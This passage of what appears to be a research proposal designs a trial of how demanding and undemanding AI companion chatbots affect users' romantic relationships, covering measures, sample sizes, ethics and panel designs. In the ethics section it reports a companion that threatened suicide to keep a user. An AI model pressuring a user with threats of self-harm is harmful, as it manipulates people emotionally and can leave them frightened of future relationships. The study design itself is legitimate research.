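The Investment Model Scale needs added questions about AI. Its questions about alternatives give dating, friends, family and being on one's own as examples, so people may not think of a chatbot. Researchers could keep the original wording, so that scores remain comparable with earlier studies, and ask separately how well an AI could meet each of the five needs the scale lists, which include intimacy and companionship. Asking about each need separately fits the idea that people judge alternatives need by need.

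The investment items measure totals, such as whether someone has put a great deal of time into the relationship. A person who has been married for ten years will probably give the same answer at the start and end of the twelve weeks, even if the couple hardly talk by then. The diaries would show that change because they record time together and disclosures each day. *The Investment Model Scale (IMS)* (Rodrigues and Lopes, 2013) offers a shorter version of the scale for repeated surveys.

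The comparison level is the weakest measure. In the 1991 surveys, the three questions about it had a reliability of only about 0.55, where 1 would mean no random error. That much error would make a true difference of 0.2 standard deviations look like about 0.15. The study would need better questions, such as how patient a good partner should be at the end of a hard day, and researchers would have to test them first. The questions should cover both what people expect and what they feel they deserve, since the two may change differently.

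#### Measuring an actual sacrifice

The stair-stepping task from 1997 requires both partners to come to a laboratory. Mattingly, Van Berkel and colleagues (2010), in *Obtaining a Behavioral Measure of Sacrifice without Assessing Romantic Couples*, used a method that needs only one partner. They told students in relationships that they could enter either themselves or their partner in a free raffle for a $25 magazine subscription. In each of two samples, of 51 and 60 students, about 30% entered their partner, and the more committed students were more likely to do so.

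The prize has to be something that only one person can use, because a couple could share money. Someone who doesn't want the prize sacrifices nothing by giving up the chance to win it, so researchers should ask both partners beforehand how much they would like it. The raffle also gives only a yes-or-no result for each person, which makes small changes hard to detect. Distinguishing a rate of 30% from one of 25% would take nearly 1,300 people per group.

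#### What the partner sees

Users may overrate their own patience, but their partners have no reason to flatter them and experience their behavior directly. For this purpose, the 1991 paper includes a version of the accommodation items in which people rate statements such as "My partner feels like yelling at me, or doing something equally nasty."

Partners' reports are useful but can't replace the user's own. When Van Lange and colleagues asked dating couples about willingness to sacrifice, people's own ratings correlated only .43 and .38 with their partners' ratings of them. Partners also have biases. A partner who resents the chatbot may notice every time the user sulks, so researchers should not tell partners which companion the user has.

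Daily diaries from both people would help resolve disagreements. If each person records any hurtful remark and what happened next, researchers can calculate the proportion of hurtful remarks to which the user responded constructively. Mattingly and colleagues point out that diaries still depend on honesty, which is another reason to collect them from both people.

### How many couples

Researchers usually want an 80% chance of detecting a real effect with a two-sided test at the 5% level. Each group then needs about 16/*d*² people, where *d* is the difference between two groups in standard deviations. The 16 is 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)², rounded, where 1.96 is the cut-off for the 5% test and 0.84 corresponds to the 80% chance. The table also allows for 16% dropout, because about that share of chatbot users did not complete every session in the three-week trial by Ibrahim and colleagues.

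| Difference to detect (*d*) | People needed per group | Recruited per group | Couples in all three groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 400 | about 480 | about 1,430 |
| 0.1 | 1,600 | about 1,900 | about 5,700 |

The smaller study would be enough to detect an effect on satisfaction like the one in the three-week trial, which was 0.20. Effects on behaviour are likely to be smaller because they are indirect. Suppose a companion lowers commitment by 0.2 standard deviations, and each standard deviation of commitment changes accommodation by 0.5 standard deviations, roughly the strongest correlation in the 1991 surveys. Accommodation then changes by 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.1 standard deviations. The difference between the two companions will probably also be smaller than the difference between either one and no companion. These comparisons matter most, so the study should have about 1,900 couples per group.

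Adjusting for people's starting scores would cut the number of couples needed by about half if first and last scores correlate at 0.7 (1 − 0.7² = 0.51). But recruiting fewer couples would be unwise, because a twelve-week trial will probably lose more people than a three-week one, and others will stay in the study but stop using the companion. If half the people assigned a companion stop using it, an effect of 0.2 among those who continue would average 0.1 across everyone assigned one.

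Refuting a prediction also requires a large sample. With 1,600 people per group, the margin of error is about 0.07 standard deviations, so a result close to zero would rule out an effect of 0.1. With 400 per group, the margin is 0.14, so even a result of zero would not rule out that effect.

Ibrahim and colleagues paid participants a median of $12 an hour. Five 20-minute sessions a week for twelve weeks would cost $240 per user at that rate, or about $900,000 for the 3,800 users in the two companion groups. Payments for questionnaires would be extra. This is expensive for a psychology study but within reach of a government funder or a large AI company.

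### Separating ability from willingness

To test the ability prediction, researchers need a task in which everyone has the same reason to behave well. After the twelve weeks, each user could have two short video calls with a trained actor who makes rude remarks. Users get no instructions for the first call. Before the second, researchers ask them to keep the conversation constructive and offer to pay them for each constructive reply. Judges who don't know which group each user was in then score both calls.

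The actor is a stranger and the pay is the same for everyone, so commitment to a partner should make little difference in the second call. If users of the undemanding companion do worse only in the first call, they have probably become less willing to hold back. If they do worse in both, they have probably become less able to. Money won't motivate everyone equally, so researchers should also ask how hard people tried and compare those who report similar effort. The calls should be by video because users of the demanding companion will have practised in text, and familiarity alone might help them in another text chat.

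A difference between users of the two companions would not be enough to support the ability prediction. Suppose people without a companion score 60 out of 100 in the paid call. If users of the undemanding companion also score 60 and users of the demanding one score 65, the second group has gained skill and nobody has lost any. If the scores are 55 and 60 instead, users of the undemanding companion have lost skill, as predicted.

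Researchers would repeat the calls two weeks and three months after withdrawing the companions. Commitment might recover quickly because the companion is no longer an alternative to the partner, but a lost skill should return only with practice. If people who used the undemanding companion are as committed as everyone else after two weeks but still do worse in the paid call, they have most likely lost some skill. If researchers tested earlier, they could mistake irritation at losing the companion for a lack of skill.

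A follow-up can also detect effects that take time to appear. In the study by Zhao and colleagues, people who gave up AI assistants for two weeks felt more competent and independent than the comparison group two weeks after the break ended, but not when it ended.

### What would support or refute each prediction

Researchers should publish their criteria before the trial begins, because with this many measures, some result will fit almost any theory.

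| Prediction | Results that would support it | Results that would refute it |
|---|---|---|
| Expectations | Users of the undemanding companion come to expect more of a partner and are less satisfied, although the diaries show no change in how the partner treats them | Expectations don't rise, or they rise and satisfaction doesn't fall |
| Alternatives | Users rate their alternatives higher by week 4, are less committed by week 8, and accommodate and sacrifice less by week 12 | Alternatives improve but commitment doesn't fall |
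| Investment | Users of either companion spend less time with their partner and confide in them less than people without one, and become less committed than they would have been | Users spend as much time with their partner and confide in them as much as people without a companion |
| Ability | Users of the undemanding companion do worse in the paid call than people without one, and still do so two weeks after losing it | All groups do equally well in the paid call, or only the demanding companion's users change, by improving |

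If the predictions are right, the two companions should have different effects on expectations and ability but similar effects on investment. Either companion could be the better alternative to a partner.

If accommodation falls but alternatives and commitment do not change, the theory's main explanation is wrong for these users, even though critics are right to worry about AI companions. Users might also benefit, since one young adult Chen and Hiniker interviewed described an AI romance as "a trial run" for human relationships. The tests should therefore be two-sided to detect benefits as well as harm.

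### Obstacles

#### Ethics

Some demands would be wrong to put in an experiment. The woman whose companion threatened suicide told Chen and Hiniker that she was afraid to try another AI relationship. Knox and colleagues recommend companions that are secure rather than needy, and suggest one might say, "I don't experience distress when offline." Following this advice, the demanding companion should ask for consideration without claiming to suffer. For instance, it could object to an insult but should not beg the user to stay.

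Both partners have to consent, because the trial might harm their relationship. Researchers should interview them separately and exclude couples in which one partner mistreats the other, since more accommodation could be dangerous in those relationships. They should also announce the companion's last day in advance and offer support afterwards.

#### People who would never have chosen a companion

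A trial like this measures the effect of giving people a companion, and those people may differ from people who seek one out. Zhao and colleagues make this point about all experiments that introduce people to AI, which is why they asked existing users to stop. A second trial could ask people who already have both a partner and an AI companion to give up the companion. If their commitment to their partner then rises, that would support the alternatives prediction among the people it most concerns. But the trial would miss anyone too attached to the companion to take part, and it couldn't show how the companion affected participants when they first started using it.

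Before the main trial, researchers could also ask participants how much they want an AI companion. If the effects are larger among those who want one more, the average effect across the whole group understates the effect on people who choose one.

#### Companions that change

*Large Language Lovers* (2026), a survey of people in close relationships with chatbots, lists model updates alongside arguments as significant events in the relationship. An update halfway through the trial could therefore upset users and spoil the comparison. Ibrahim and colleagues avoided this by using one fixed version of GPT-4o. An open model run on the researchers' own computers would be safer still, because no company could withdraw it. But by the time the results appear, people will be using newer companions.

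Users can change a companion too. The same survey covers the "steering strategies" people use to shape their companions, and someone assigned the demanding companion might coax it into agreeing with everything. Researchers would have to check samples of the conversations every week, with the users' permission.

#### Effects that take years

Expectations may shift within weeks, but an adult is unlikely to lose a social skill in three months, and a marriage can survive a long period of neglect. A null result for ability would therefore be weak evidence about the effects of ten years with a companion. Simply extending the trial would not solve this, because too many participants could drop out. If 16% of those remaining dropped out every three months, only a quarter would remain after two years (0.84⁸ = 0.25), and couples who had broken up would probably be among the first to drop out.

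### Panels, product changes and usage records

Panel studies, which survey the same people repeatedly, can run for much longer than an experiment. Both partners in several thousand couples could complete the Investment Model Scale every six months for five years. Some would start using AI companions during that time, and researchers could see whether commitment fell before or after they started. The survey should ask how people use AI companions as well as whether they do. Zhang and colleagues distinguish how much a chatbot is part of someone's daily life, how far they treat it as a companion, and how much they tell it. The investment prediction mainly concerns how much they tell it. A panel can establish the order of events, but it can't rule out a common cause, such as losing a job.

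Product changes can help with that problem if a company introduces them at different times in different places. Suppose a company makes its companion less agreeable in Canada in March and in Australia in September. If users' satisfaction with their partners rises by 0.3 points in Canada between February and August, and by 0.1 in Australia, the estimated effect is 0.2 points. This assumes that satisfaction would otherwise have changed by the same amount in both countries, which is more plausible if earlier surveys show it changing similarly in both. Replika's removal of erotic role-play in 2023 doesn't allow this comparison because it affected everyone at once. Choosing at random which users get a change first would be a better design.

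Companies also have exact records of when people talk to their AI companions and for how long. These would show whether use grows in the evenings, when couples are usually together, and whether it rises after a quarrel that both partners noted in their diaries. But the records don't show how users treat their partners, so they are useful mainly when users agree to link them to a survey. The conversations are more sensitive because they may contain secrets that a partner never agreed to share. Independent researchers would also need a guarantee that they could publish whatever they found, since a company whose product weakened marriages would have little reason to disclose that.
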